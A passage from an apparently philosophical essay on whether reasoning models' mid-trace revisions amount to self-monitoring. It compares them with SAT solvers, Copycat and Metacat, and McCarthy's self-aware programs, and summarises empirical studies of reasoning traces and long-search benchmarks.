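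These models had learned a single task, and no one can check the free-form trace of a general reasoning model so strictly. Kambhampati and colleagues also limit their claim to whether users can read traces as explanations. They exempt research on how the tokens help the model, and they allow that some passages may happen to match what a human reader takes them to mean. The companion study *Beyond Semantics* (2025) grants that traces may be open to mechanistic analysis, but holds that the evidence linking them to internal computations is only circumstantial. The sceptic can use this work to dismiss "Wait" as evidence of self-monitoring, but it doesn't establish that no monitoring took place inside the model.

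### Whether changes of course improve answers

If revisions came from effective self-monitoring, we might expect them to help. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested this on more than a million traces in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*. They trained small Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using the type of reinforcement learning that DeepSeek used for R1. The tasks were cryptic crossword clues, the 500 mathematics problems in the MATH-500 benchmark, and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding vehicles around a crowded grid to free one car. They saved 20 versions of the smallest model, one every 50 training steps, and sampled eight answers per problem from each version at each of four levels of randomness.

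Another model, GPT-4o, then labeled each trace by whether it contained a "shift", meaning an explicit change of strategy partway through. Its labels agreed well with those of human raters. Shifts appeared in only 6.31% of traces. For the smallest model, traces with a shift were correct 2.57% of the time, compared with 16.44% for traces without one.

That gap is misleading because more than four-fifths of this model's shifts came from Rush Hour, which it almost never solved, whether or not it shifted. In mathematics, 14.4% of traces with a shift were correct, against 32.7% of those without, but the difference shrank to about 8 percentage points when comparing traces on the same problem. In crosswords, 20.1% of traces with a shift were correct, against 9.6% of those without, but shifts were rare and the advantage was not statistically reliable in the same-problem comparison.

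They also defined an "Aha!" moment more strictly. A version k of the model has one on a given problem if, for chosen thresholds δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃:

1. Pᵢ(correct) < δ₁ for every earlier version i
2. Pᵢ(shift) < δ₂ for every earlier version i
3. Pₖ(correct | shift) − Pₖ(correct) > δ₃

Even with lenient thresholds, the researchers found very few cases where earlier versions failed on a problem and rarely changed course on it, while the current version does better when it changes course.

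They conclude that shifts are symptoms of unstable reasoning, not a mechanism for self-correction. The low accuracy of traces with shifts doesn't show this by itself, because a model that changed course whenever it noticed trouble would also do so mostly in traces that were going badly. Comparing traces on the same problem only partly removes this difficulty, since a model can go wrong in one attempt and not in another.

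A better test is whether shifts occur when the model is uncertain. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro measured uncertainty by the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token,

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. H is low when the model puts nearly all the probability on one token. A rise of one standard deviation in average entropy went with roughly double the odds of a shift in crosswords, but in mathematics it went with a fall of about 40%. So in mathematics, where a shift looks most like the correction of an error, shifts were more common in the traces with lower uncertainty. That is awkward for anyone who thinks that the model shifts because it registers its own doubt. However, the measure averages over a whole response, so it could miss a brief rise just before the "Wait".

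The researchers also asked the model again after its first answer, adding a line that told it to reconsider and think step by step. Accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second attempt corrected 50,574 wrong answers and made 23,500 right ones wrong. Some of the gain may come simply from trying twice. Still, when prompted, these models could often correct answers that they had left uncorrected on their own, which suggests that they lacked a reliable trigger for reconsidering more than the ability to do better.

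The study is less informative about small corrections. A model that replaces 58 with 68 and continues hasn't changed its strategy, so the trace would probably not count as containing a shift. The detector also relied on explicit wording and could miss unstated changes of approach. Much larger models may behave differently. GPT-4o's traces with shifts were also less accurate on MATH-500, but DeepSeek-R1 produced too few shifts in the same test for a stable comparison.

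### Human corrections under the sceptic's standard

A person can also write 58, redo the multiplication and write 68. If the model's correction doesn't count as self-monitoring because a test on the numbers explains it, then the person's correction doesn't seem to count either. A sceptic who rejects that conclusion about the person must name a difference between the person and the search program, then check whether the reasoning model differs from the program in the same way.

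Carruthers accepts most of this consequence. He and Williams base their account of the monkeys on research into human decisions, and they also apply it to people who skip difficult trials. People say they skipped because they felt uncertain, but they are practised at interpreting behaviour, including their own, and often poor at identifying which of their mental states caused an action. So most human error correction might not need metarepresentation either.

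A person who imagines an action and feels that it will go badly is doing something much richer than a search program that runs out of columns to try. The sceptic claims only that neither process has to represent the system's own states. On Carruthers's account, people do represent their own states when they explicitly judge how confident they are, and for this they use the ability that lets them understand other minds.

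Carruthers had predicted that a person could have one of the two abilities without the other, and Nicholson, Williams, Carruthers and others later tested this with autistic and non-autistic adults. The autistic adults did as well as the others at skipping difficult trials, but worse at judging their own confidence. In both groups, the correlation between the two tasks was close to zero. Carruthers and Williams concede that skipping might still involve a separate, implicit kind of metacognition, though they see little reason to believe in one.

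The sceptic's position is therefore consistent, but the sceptic must accept that the typists whom Dehaene and colleagues cite, who slow down after errors they haven't consciously noticed, may not be monitoring themselves at all.

Since the sceptic explains revisions by the content of what the model has written, the most telling evidence would come from tests that hold that content fixed. If a model reliably treated a wrong line in its own trace differently from the same line in someone else's, and the difference depended on how it had produced the line, the content alone couldn't explain it. It would also matter if a single internal signal drove both the model's revisions and its explicit statements of confidence, even among problems of equal difficulty. Nicholson and colleagues looked for this kind of link in people and did not find it.

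### Programs that hold facts about themselves

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, supports the permissive view. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he considers it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine if doing so expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. Even someone with a full listing of a program may be unable to observe its current state, and may find a belief easier to reason about than the code. McCarthy is willing to say that thermostats have beliefs. "The solver believes that x₁ and x₄ cannot both be true" also passes his test, because it lets us predict which combination the solver will avoid from now on.

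That belief is about a formula, though, not about the solver. McCarthy adds that the machines people have found useful to build rarely have beliefs about beliefs. He also ascribes mental qualities one at a time, so ascribing beliefs freely doesn't commit him to ascribing self-awareness just as freely.

*Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States* (McCarthy, 1995) defines a program's consciousness of self as having certain kinds of facts about its own mental processes and state of mind. For instance, a robot might conclude that the information in its memory cannot settle a question and that it must look elsewhere. McCarthy wrote that no program yet had this kind of consciousness in full, although some had components of it. He kept revising the paper until 2002, and a later abstract uses the term "introspective knowledge" for what a system learns by observing its own conscious information.

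Some of McCarthy's examples come close to ordinary search. *Notes on Self-Awareness* (McCarthy 2004) considers colouring a map of the United States with four colours so that no neighbouring states match. California has only three neighbours, so a colour will always be left for it, and a program can postpone it to the end. Once California is set aside, Arizona has only three neighbours left and can also wait. The program postpones every state in this way, then colours the whole map without backtracking. McCarthy says that this involves a form of self-awareness. The program uses its count of each state's neighbours to reorder its own goals, and McCarthy calls postponing a goal a mental action, which gives a reply to sceptics who say that the program merely counts neighbours.

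In another example, a reasoning program runs a theorem prover that someone else wrote. It checks the prover's intermediate results, and if too many are redundant, it restarts the prover with different starting conditions and forbids statements of a certain form. A solver that restarts after a set number of backtracks is similar but cruder, because it counts its failures without checking what it has produced. McCarthy wanted more than either, and hoped that a theorem prover called SNARK would one day observe that it was slow because it kept proving equivalent lemmas. He doubted that this would take any special mechanism for self-observation. But he also thought that self-awareness was unlikely to be useful in a program that just computes an answer, as most solvers do.

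Joanna Bryson, who builds AI systems, recalls in *Crude, Cheesy, Second-Rate Consciousness* (2009) that colleagues told her consciousness was a special sort of self-knowledge, namely being aware of what you are thinking. She points out that a programmer can set up a program to report exactly which instruction it is executing and what values are in its memory. Debugging software does this routinely. If perfect memory were enough for consciousness, video recorders would be conscious, and if access to one's own processing were enough, ordinary computers would be too.

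By this measure, a clause-learning solver has better access to its own processing than a reasoning model, because the solver can look up which clause forced each value. But Bryson does not conclude that debuggers are conscious. She suspects that self-awareness seems important to us because so much of what goes on in us is hidden, and she proposes a stricter definition of consciousness. Under this definition, several processes must compete for attention, and a special process must act on the winner and help choose the next action. The system should also normally remember the winner for a while. She thinks some robots already meet these conditions crudely.

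### Testing a clause-learning solver

In *The Philosophy of Metacognition*, Proust (2014) defines metacognition as the set of capacities by which an operating cognitive subsystem is "evaluated or represented by another subsystem in a context-sensitive way". This is a thin sense of self-monitoring because it doesn't require a solver to have thoughts about thoughts.

The requirement of a second subsystem excludes even some processes that adjust for how reliable their inputs are. Nagel (2014), in *The Meanings of Metacognition*, gives the example of combining the senses. As darkness falls, people rely less on sight and more on touch and hearing, in almost exactly the right proportions. According to the research she cites, blurred signals produce a wider spread of activity among neurons and so automatically count for less, without any part of the brain having to use an estimate of how reliable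 sight is. This differs from metacognition proper, in which information about one subsystem becomes an input to another.

The four queens program fails this requirement because backtracking is just what its main loop does when no columns are left. A clause-learning solver does better, because it passes each conflict to a separate procedure for analysis. It also has a counter that triggers restarts. The analysis procedure and the counter satisfy different parts of Proust's definition.

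| Part of the definition | Conflict analysis | Restarting after a set count |
|---|---|---|
| another subsystem | passes: it takes the records of earlier deductions as input | passes, but only as a counter and a rule |
| evaluates or represents | represents the deductions but never questions them | measures effort, much as a kitchen timer measures minutes |
| context-sensitive | passes: its result depends on how the conflict arose | fails if the schedule is fixed in advance |
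| an operating cognitive subsystem | the definition doesn't settle whether deduction in a solver is cognitive | the same |

Conflict analysis also weakens the sceptic's explanation of retreat. In the earlier example, the solver set x₁ first and x₃ last, ran into a conflict, learned ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₄ and kept x₁. If it had set x₃ first and x₁ last, it would have reached the same values and the same conflict, but it would have learned ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₃ and kept x₃. The formula and the values are identical in the two cases, so they can't explain the difference. The explanation must also include the order in which the solver set the variables, which it stores and consults.

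A sceptic can compare these records to a bookmark. A reader uses a bookmark to decide where to resume, but it isn't a thought about her reading. Proust's definition leaves open whether a stored level number represents the solver's processing or only marks a place.

Proust's fuller account is stricter. It holds that metacognition concerns the properties of a cognitive process, not the contents it produces. *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition* (Proust, 2019) mentions cues such as how long an answer takes to arrive and how many alternatives a question brings to mind. These cues produce feelings of confidence or doubt, and people and animals learn from experience how far to trust them. A count of backtracks resembles these cues more than a learned clause does, but a solver with a fixed restart schedule never learns how far to trust the count. A solver that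 learned from past runs when restarting helps would come closer to metacognition in Proust's sense.

In *Metareasoning*, Cox and Raja (2008) give a model designed for software. Like Nelson and Narens's framework, it links an object level to a meta-level through monitoring and control. It adds a ground level, where the system acts in the world.

A typical solver does nothing at the ground level, but it may still qualify, since Meta-AQUA, a story-understanding program that Cox and Raja use as an example, doesn't act in the world either. If we put the solver's decisions and deductions at the object level and its conflict analysis and restarts at the meta-level, it has both monitoring and control. It also keeps the kind of explicit record of its reasoning that Cox and Raja describe as a more developed form of monitoring.

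The solver never makes what Cox and Raja call the most basic decision in classical metareasoning, which is whether to keep reasoning or act. A planner that always has a current best plan must weigh the expected benefit of a better one against what it would lose by delaying. The solver just continues until it finds a solution, proves that there is none or reaches a limit that someone else set. Even its restart schedule is based on its designers' earlier judgment about how runs tend to go. The solver also has no model of itself, which for Cox and Raja would include which kinds of reasoning it is good and bad at.

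However, the model doesn't define where the object level ends. A programmer could just as well describe conflict analysis as one more step in solving the formula, which would put the whole solver at the object level. Cox and Raja offer their scheme as a way to organise and compare theories, and it works better for that than as a test.

The reasoning model is harder to classify than the solver because one network produces both the sum and the "Wait". The network may contain a part that evaluates what other parts have computed, or a doubtful figure may just make "Wait" more probable, much as a blurred signal from the eyes automatically gets less weight. Only the first would satisfy Proust's definition, and the trace doesn't show which is happening. Adding a second model to monitor the first, as *SOMA* proposes, would provide the separate subsystem the definition requires, but the pair would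 then be monitoring itself, rather than the reasoning model alone. So someone who accepts that the solver monitors itself needs further evidence to say the same of the reasoning model.

### The charge of cheapness

As with the earlier example of keeping one's balance, the worry is that definitions like Proust's are too broad. In *Unwitting Self-Awareness?*, Langland-Hassan considers what follows if representing one's own states without concepts is enough for metacognition. Metacognition would then occur wherever one cognitive process has the job of controlling or calibrating another, even in swatting a fly. If self-monitoring is that common, finding it in a reasoning model is no evidence about whether the model is aware of itself.

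He also discusses a challenge from the psychologist Josef Perner. An animal that skips a trial may have judged that the trial is difficult, not that the animal itself is uncertain. That judgment is about the trial even though how difficult it seems depends on the animal, just as "this room is hot" is about the room even though how hot it seems depends on who is in it. A count of backtracks likewise shows that a problem is proving hard without showing anything about the solver's own abilities.

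Defenders of the permissive view can answer that self-monitoring comes in degrees and that only the higher degrees bear on self-awareness. The four queens program ranks lowest, and a clause-learning solver ranks a little higher. A system that estimated how likely its own steps were to be right, and applied what it had learned to unfamiliar tasks, would rank considerably higher, and higher still if it could represent the estimate as its own uncertainty. This answer gives up the inference that the critics object to, because it accepts that the solver's level of self-monitoring does not justify calling a system self-aware.

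Langland-Hassan suggests how the low end of the scale could matter to self-awareness. To know that you don't know something, you may only need to find the question difficult and follow a rule such as "if the question is very difficult, believe that you do not know the answer". The judgment of difficulty is about the question, but it is an essential part of this knowledge about yourself. A solver that counts backtracks has at most this part, since nothing in it can go on to form the belief that it doesn't know the answer. A reasoning model can write "I don't know", so we can ask whether a signal of difficulty leads it to do so.

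The results from Nicholson and colleagues count against this suggestion. If skipping difficult trials used a component of explicit confidence judgments, people who were good at one should tend to be good at the other, but they did not. Proust draws a different lesson from similar findings. In one study, children aged about three and a half learned which objects went with which animals. Their stated confidence was no higher for pairs they remembered than for pairs they had forgotten, yet they looked longer at faces expressing high confidence when they had answered correctly. She takes this to mean that there are two forms of metacognition, one that guides behaviour without concepts and one that uses them. She says her dispute with Carruthers is partly over how to define "metacognition". But if the two forms are as separate as the adult results suggest, finding the first in a machine gives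 little reason to expect the second.

Evidence could still change the mind of someone with the permissive view, because even thin self-monitoring requires that information about the process affect what the system does next. If a solver did just as well when it restarted at random moments as when it followed its count, we would have no reason to think that keeping the count was useful monitoring. Similarly, research on reasoning models might find that revisions are no more likely after a wrong step than after a right one with similar wording, and that no internal sign of trouble affects when they occur. Someone who accepted that finding could still regard a solver's use of its records as self-monitoring, but would have to conclude that the model's revisions are not.

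## Whether flexibility marks the difference

The four queens program can undo only its choice of column for a queen, because that is the only kind of choice its programmer provided for. No failure will lead it to change its notation or check whether it has misread the puzzle. A truth maintenance system can withdraw much more, but only beliefs that it has stored with their justifications. In a reasoning model's trace, a later line can revise any earlier one.

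Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, print part of a trace that shows how far this can go. Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was looking for the smallest positive whole number m for which m⁴ + 1 is divisible by 17². Since 2⁴ + 1 = 17, it tried numbers of the form 2 + 17t and arrived at

15 · 17t ≡ −16 (mod 17²)

This has no solution, because 17 divides the left side but not the right. The model then wrote that a standard theorem, Hensel's lemma, guarantees a solution, so the mistake had to be in its own expansion of (2 + 17t)⁴ + 1. The right side should indeed have been −17. (The model still got the problem wrong in the end. Its answer, 134, meets the condition, but so does 110.)

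A defender of reasoning models might argue from cases like this that a system able to reconsider anything it has done must be keeping track of what it has done. Here, a failure led the model to reconsider a step that nobody had marked as provisional, and it could also have dropped the method or reread the question.

### Three kinds of flexibility

That argument treats three abilities as one. Suppose someone has lost her keys. She may be good at finding many kinds of things in many places, which reflects the range of problems she can handle. She may be able to reconsider whether she took the keys out at all, which reflects the range of assumptions she can revise. Or she may notice that she has opened the same drawer four times and stop opening it, which reflects sensitivity to her own pattern of failure. She could have this last ability even if she never searched more than one room.

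She needs information about her own search only to notice the repetition. She can handle more problems by knowing more, and revise more by thinking of more alternatives, without keeping track of how the search is going.

### General-purpose backtracking and its critics

The range of problems a system can handle has little to do with whether it monitors itself, as old software shows. A SAT solver works on any problem that can be written as clauses. PLANNER, which Carl Hewitt designed for artificial intelligence research around 1970, was even more general, because it was a programming language with automatic backtracking built in.

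Sussman and McDermott (1972), in *Why Conniving is Better than Planning*, objected that automatic backtracking encourages inefficient algorithms and "conceals what is happening from the user". They also thought PLANNER's commands had powerful names but only superficial power. They offered an alternative language, CONNIVER, which gave the programmer more control over the search.

Automatic backtracking could also leave a program without information about its own failures, because returning to an earlier choice undid what the program had worked out since, including anything that might have shown why the attempt failed. *The Use of Dependency Relationships in the Control of Reasoning* (Doyle, 1976) reports that the method fell out of favour after a version called MICRO-PLANNER made it almost unavoidable, and that systems tied to the order of events had to derive discarded results again. It also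 describes programs that kept an explicit record of their past, present and future actions, and others that had "meta rules" for choosing a strategy, or even for deciding how to choose one. Neither feature depended on handling a wider range of problems than PLANNER did.

The range of revision looks more promising, since most search programs work with a single fixed description of the problem. Singh's *Failure-Directed Reformulation* (1998) presents a small program that could change its description. Its task was to get a large cardboard box through a small door. The program first represented the box as a solid block, which suggested turning it, but the box was too big. It traced this failure to an aspect of the representation and followed a stored link to another representation, in which the box was a folded sheet of cardboard. That suggested unfolding the box and sliding it through. Sussman's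 debugging program of 1972 had also diagnosed its failures, but it used the diagnosis to repair a procedure rather than to replace the description of the problem.

People might call such a change of view an insight. But Singh had put both representations into the program beforehand, along with the link between them. If R is the set of available descriptions, and A(r) is the set of actions that description r allows, the program chooses among pairs

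(r, a), where r ∈ R and a ∈ A(r)

and a new description is one more choice that it can undo. For a reasoning model, R is so large that nobody could list it. That gives the model more places to go after a failure, but it doesn't show that the model keeps track of its search, any more than a sudoku solver monitors itself better on a larger grid.

In Singh's program, the way an attempt fails determines which description comes next. A larger set of options wouldn't provide this. Similarly, the model in the Qwen trace worked out where its mistake was from the way the equation failed.

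### Copycat and Metacat

Two programs that solve letter puzzles allow a cleaner comparison. Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell developed the first, Copycat, to study how people make analogies. In a typical puzzle, abc changes to abd, and the program has to change xyz in the same way. The obvious rule is to replace the last letter with its successor, but z has no successor in Copycat's alphabet. One answer is xyd, which follows the rule that the last letter becomes d. Another is wyz, which comes from treating xyz as the mirror image of abc and moving its first letter back instead of its last letter forward.

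In Copycat, many small pieces of code called codelets each make a minor and partly random decision, such as grouping some letters or breaking up an existing group. A number called the temperature measures how well organised the program's current interpretation is. It starts high, and the codelets decide mostly at random. As a coherent interpretation forms, the temperature falls, which makes their decisions more predictable. Marshall (2002), in *Metacat*, calls this "a very crude mechanism for self-watching", because the results of the program's actions influence what it does next.

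The mechanism is too crude to prevent repetition. On xyz, Copycat usually tries to take the successor of z and fails. It often repeats this, sometimes thirty or forty times, before happening on another approach. It has no memory of its actions, so it cannot distinguish the fortieth failure from the first. In *Beyond Copycat*, Marshall and Hofstadter (1996) had already identified the underlying weakness: Copycat looks for patterns in the letters but not in its own processing. At the time, they were more concerned that the program couldn't explain why one answer was better than another.

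Marshall's Metacat, the successor to Copycat, keeps all of Copycat's components and adds a log of important events, such as a new rule, a new answer or a failure. In one run on the xyz puzzle, it ran 1,558 codelets but logged only twelve events, two of them failed attempts to take the successor of z. Metacat stores each failure with the ideas, or themes, that were most active at the time. On xyz, one of these is usually that letters in the same position correspond, so that a goes with x, b with y and c with z.

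Each theme has an activation between −100 and +100. A positive value encourages codelets to build structures that fit the theme, and a negative value discourages them. Metacat responds to repeated failure in the following steps:

1. An attempt fails, and the program logs the failure with its active themes.
2. Codelets called Jootsers, short for "jumping out of the system", look for similar failures in the log. The more there are, the more likely a Jootser is to act.
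3. The Jootser sets a theme that the failures share to a strongly negative value.
4. Other codelets then tend to build alternatives, which may lead to an answer such as wyz.
5. When no important event has occurred for a while, another codelet releases the theme and measures how much progress followed.

Metacat also responds when it stalls without failing outright. If the codelets have stopped building anything new, there may be no particular idea causing the problem, so Metacat checks whether something is missing. If it lacks a good rule, for example, it makes the codelets that look for rules more likely to run.

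None of this guarantees success. In another puzzle, eqe changes to qeq and Metacat has to change abbbc in the same way. It formed one rule to swap the letters, which makes no sense with three different letters, and another to change the string's three parts to q, e and q, which would have given qeeeq. Metacat favours abstract rules, so from about step 1,100 it kept trying the swap for some 3,000 steps. At step 4,280 a Jootser suppressed one of the themes involved. A second Jootser suppressed two themes at once, which left the program unable to build anything until it released them. A third intervention also failed. At step 5,933 a Jootser found all three interventions in the log, with no progress from the last two, and the program stopped.

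When Metacat stopped, it printed a message that this was getting boring and that it couldn't think of anything else to try. The wording is no better evidence of self-monitoring than a "Wait" printed by a sudoku solver. Marshall's *Metacat Home Page* describes a menu option that switches all the commentary to a more neutral tone. The evidence for self-monitoring is the log and its effect on what the program does next.

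Metacat's advantage over Copycat comes from information about its own attempts, which changes what it tries. Its search space is no wider, since both programs work on the same letter puzzles with the same concepts about letters. Metacat is a better candidate for metacognition, as Proust defines it, than a clause-learning solver, because one part of the program evaluates how another part is doing, and the evaluation depends on the history of the run. Metacat can also stop because it is making no progress, which typical solvers don't do.

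A learned clause also prevents repetition, but it rests on a proof. Metacat has no proof that an idea is wrong just because it keeps failing, so it only discourages the idea for a while.

Marshall wrote all of this by hand. A program can therefore be sensitive to its own pattern of failure without having learned to be. Anyone who credits a reasoning model with self-monitoring because of that sensitivity has to credit Metacat with it too.

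### How well reasoning models keep track of a search

A reasoning model automatically has something like Metacat's log, because its trace remains part of its input, but it may not use this record well. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, studied six models available by spring 2025, including DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's o3. They call a search systematic if all its steps are legal, it reaches a solution, and every part of it helps either to find a solution or to rule out an alternative. They chose eight tasks with known procedures and required a fixed format for the reasoning, so that a program could check it.

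One task was the 24 game, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. For 12, 13, 2 and 8, one solution is 8 × (2 + 13 − 12). Claude Sonnet 3.7 found it, but along the way it calculated 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 = 19 several times. QwQ-32B, another Alibaba model, repeated the same loop of failed attempts 90 times and used up its token budget. This is like Copycat's trouble with the letter z, except that QwQ's earlier failures were in its input.

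In another task, the models had to list every distinct ordering of some items, which could include a few duplicates. All six models missed a larger share of the orderings as the number of orderings increased, and this share grew faster for the smaller models.

Lu and colleagues use a simple calculation to show why short problems can hide such weaknesses. Suppose that a search consists of d two-way decisions in a row, that m of the possible end points are solutions, and that q is the chance of not overlooking a needed branch at any one decision. The chance of finding at least one solution is then

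p = 1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m

If q is 0.9 and there are ten solutions, the chance of success is about 99% with 11 decisions, 35% with 31 and 5% with 51. The formula treats the solutions as independent, although two may lie beyond the same overlooked branch. Still, it shows why success on short problems is weak evidence that a model searches systematically.

Lu and colleagues suspect that the models repeat themselves because they have no explicit record of the states they have visited. But a model can also fail at a long task by losing its place. Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026), in *SokoBench*, tested DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and GPT-oss 120B on a version of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban that requires almost no search. The player, box and goal are in a straight corridor, so the solution is to keep moving in one direction. Performance still fell consistently once the solution took more than about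 25 moves. Monti and colleagues suggest that small counting errors add up. A model with a 1% chance of a slip at each step would complete 25 steps correctly 78% of the time, but 100 steps only 37%. A poor result on a long search is therefore weak evidence about whether a model registers repeated failure.

*LongReasonArena* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2025) looks at both difficulties. It has models work through programming problems without running code, and grades each task by the number of lines a computer executes to solve it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the 14 models.

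| Model | 100 to 10,000 lines | 10,000 to 100,000 lines | 100,000 to 1 million lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.2 | 48.3 | 27.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.1 | 29.1 | 17.6 |
| o3 | 65.4 | 36.6 | 22.4 |
| QwQ | 56.2 | 20.6 | 13.4 |
| GPT-4o (not a reasoning model) | 25.0 | 7.3 | 4.3 |

These scores make the best models look weaker than they are, because Ding and colleagues removed every problem that GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.5 solved in all five attempts at the hardest level. Both models date from 2025, and later ones may score higher. GPT-5's own score on the longest tasks rose to 33.6% with a higher effort setting. People find the tasks hard too, and seven computer science students got only 75% right on 20 questions from the easiest level.

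The more relevant result comes from a word search, in which QwQ had to trace a word through neighbouring letters in a grid. Ding and colleagues describe an example in which it repeatedly checked the same two paths without exploring further. They also had GPT-5 examine QwQ's wrong answers across the benchmark. GPT-5 found failures of backtracking in 89.2% of them and failures to retrieve earlier information in 71.1%. The backtracking figure covers both getting stuck on one passage and exploring too few alternatives, so it doesn't show how often QwQ repeated itself. There is also no comparable figure for correct answers.

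Ding and colleagues add that current models can usually check whether a path has already come up in a long text if that is their only task, but often fail when they have to keep checking during a search. So these models don't reliably look for repetitions while they are searching, even though they could often detect one if asked.

Some researchers supply the missing sensitivity from outside the model. *Escaping Reasoning Basin Collapse with History-Biased Search* (2026) deals with programs that choose which of a model's partial solutions to develop further. These programs typically score each candidate with little regard for the computation already used on the same strategy. The paper's method, BASIN, summarises each candidate's main idea in a sentence, groups candidates that have compatible ideas and predict the same answer, and adds a growing penalty for groups that the search keeps choosing.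 This closely resembles what Metacat does with themes. However, the record and the penalty lie outside the reasoning model, as does the second model in *SOMA*.

### When revisions cluster

The Qwen trace with the faulty equation is one of 6,000 from the model's attempts at 60 problems from an American mathematics competition, 100 per problem. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi had the same model, with its reasoning mode switched off, score every line for how clearly it revised something. At moderate score thresholds, at least 93% of correct traces and more than 99% of wrong ones contained a revision. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found that shifts were much rarer, but they studied other models and counted only explicit changes of strategy.

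Nearly every trace contained revisions, so their timing distinguished correct traces from wrong ones better than their presence did. On the 2024 problems, the first revision typically came after about 2,000 words in correct traces and about 3,000 in wrong ones. In the last twentieth of the trace, revisions made up 4% to 5% of the lines in correct traces, compared with 21% to 25% in wrong ones. Wrong traces also averaged almost five clusters of revisions (groups with gaps of at most 500 words), compared with fewer than two in correct traces. The researchers found the same tendency in Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning and the newer Qwen3.5-9B, although it was weaker on a set of science questions.

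A late cluster could mean that the model is stuck as Copycat was, returning to the same idea each time, or that it keeps detecting real trouble and trying something new without success. The counts don't distinguish these cases because they don't record whether successive revisions concern the same idea. As with the shifts, hard problems may also account for part of the difference.

Even a system that counted its revisions perfectly might gain little information from them early on. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi built a filter that used the revisions so far to discard unfinished traces that seemed likely to fail. At 2,000 words, the filter did far better than discarding every trace that ran longer, but barely better than discarding nothing. It removed 22% of the traces for the 2024 problems, and 73.5% of the rest were correct, compared with 73.2% of the full set. At 5,000 words, the remaining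 traces were less accurate than the full set. The filter helped noticeably only at 12,000 words, where it raised accuracy to 79.4%.

### Telling monitoring apart from a wider search

To test whether a model changes course because of its own pattern of failure, we need failures that provide no new information about the problem. Copycat's second failure to take the successor of z, for example, reveals nothing new about the alphabet. If a system carries on after four identical failures and changes course after the fifth, the problem doesn't explain the change, but the repetition might.

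An experimenter could use problems with two plausible methods, A and B, and describe both in the question, so that the range of options is the same throughout. She would then write partial traces in which method A has failed n times in the same way, let the model continue, and measure

P(the next attempt uses B | n failures of A)

If the model has many options but is not sensitive to its own history, it should switch to an alternative about as often after five failures as after one. Copycat would do this on its own puzzles, whereas Metacat becomes more likely to leave a failing idea as the number of failures rises.

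The experimenter would also need traces of the same length in which A fails only once and the rest is neutral text, in case length alone makes a model switch. She should word each failure differently, too. Lu and colleagues point out that language models may favour short, repetitive continuations, which could keep a model on method A even if it registered the failures. An increase in switching despite that tendency would be good evidence of sensitivity to failure, though it would not show that the model registers the failures as its own.

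None of the studies above includes a test of this kind, and their results suggest that sensitivity in models from 2025 is unreliable at best. But even a clear positive result would only show that a reasoning model can do what Metacat does with a log and some hand-written codelets. A defender who relied on that result would have to accept that Metacat monitors itself too, or find something relevant that Metacat lacks. One candidate is that the reasoning model would do this without anyone having written a Jootser for it.

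## Whether a learned trigger marks the difference

A reasoning model learns when to write "Wait" during training, without anyone writing the condition for it. In contrast, a programmer decided that the four queens program should go back a row when it has no columns left to test, and Marshall decided what should make a Jootser act. Someone who thinks this difference matters can say that the solver only carries out its programmer's test for failure, whereas the model has a test of its own.

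"A test of its own" can mean a test the model acquired or a test about the model. Someone who has taught herself to recognise poisonous mushrooms has a skill of her own, but the skill is about mushrooms. Self-monitoring needs a test about the system itself, so a defender of reasoning models has to explain why acquiring a test would make the test more likely to be about the system.

### Why the origin of a trigger might matter

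The best explanation is that training may have shaped the trigger around the model's own errors. A cook who tastes the soup after twenty minutes because she is following a recipe differs from one who has oversalted several soups and now tastes whenever she has salted in a hurry. The second cook's habit comes from her own errors, and its timing carries information about them. If a model often slips in a certain internal state, and revising in that state leads to more correct answers, training that rewards correct answers should strengthen the link between that state and revising. The programmer of a sudoku solver has no reason to build in such a link, because a correctly written solver has no characteristic slips.

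This makes it plausible that the trigger tracks the model's errors, but doesn't guarantee it. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for correct answers and correct formatting, not for noticing mistakes. A habit of rechecking every tenth line would also catch some errors and earn some reward, even though its timing would not depend on where the errors were.

The best reply is that two systems with the same workings monitor themselves equally well or badly, whatever their histories. How well a trigger tracks errors depends on two probabilities:

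P(revision | the last step was wrong) and P(revision | the last step was right)

Suppose someone typed billions of random numbers into a machine and happened to reproduce a trained model's parameters. The machine would give every token the same probability as the trained model does. If the trained model monitors itself, it's hard to see how this machine wouldn't. Ordinary practice is close to this, since the computers that run a model for its users load the parameters from a file and took no part in the training.

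A defender could object that those computers run copies of something that was trained, whereas the lucky machine doesn't. Some philosophers hold that what a mechanism is for depends on its history, and on their view the lucky machine's trigger isn't *for* catching errors. But it would catch exactly as many errors as the trained trigger, and whether a system tracks how its own processing is going depends on what it does while it is running.

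The origin of a trigger matters as evidence. A calibration certificate is a good reason to trust a thermometer, but we need it less if we can test the thermometer in boiling water. Similarly, if we can test how a model's revisions relate to its errors, the result should count for more than the fact that the model learned to revise.

The proposed distinction also misclassifies some systems. Some solvers learn when to backtrack, and some language models have learned to backtrack by imitating a solver.

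### Solvers that learn when to restart

Clause-learning solvers usually restart by hand-written rules, but the solver in Liang, Oh and colleagues' *Machine Learning-Based Restart Policy for CDCL SAT Solvers* (2018) learns during each run when to restart.

Their policy relies on literal block distance (LBD), a measure of how useful a learned clause is. A clause's LBD is the number of different decision levels among its variables. In the clause ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₄ from the earlier example, the solver had set x₁ at level 1 and x₄ at level 3, so the LBD is 2. A clause with a low LBD tends to rule out more of the search space. Liang and colleagues found that clauses with high LBDs tend to follow one another, so a solver can partly predict the quality of its next clause from the last few.

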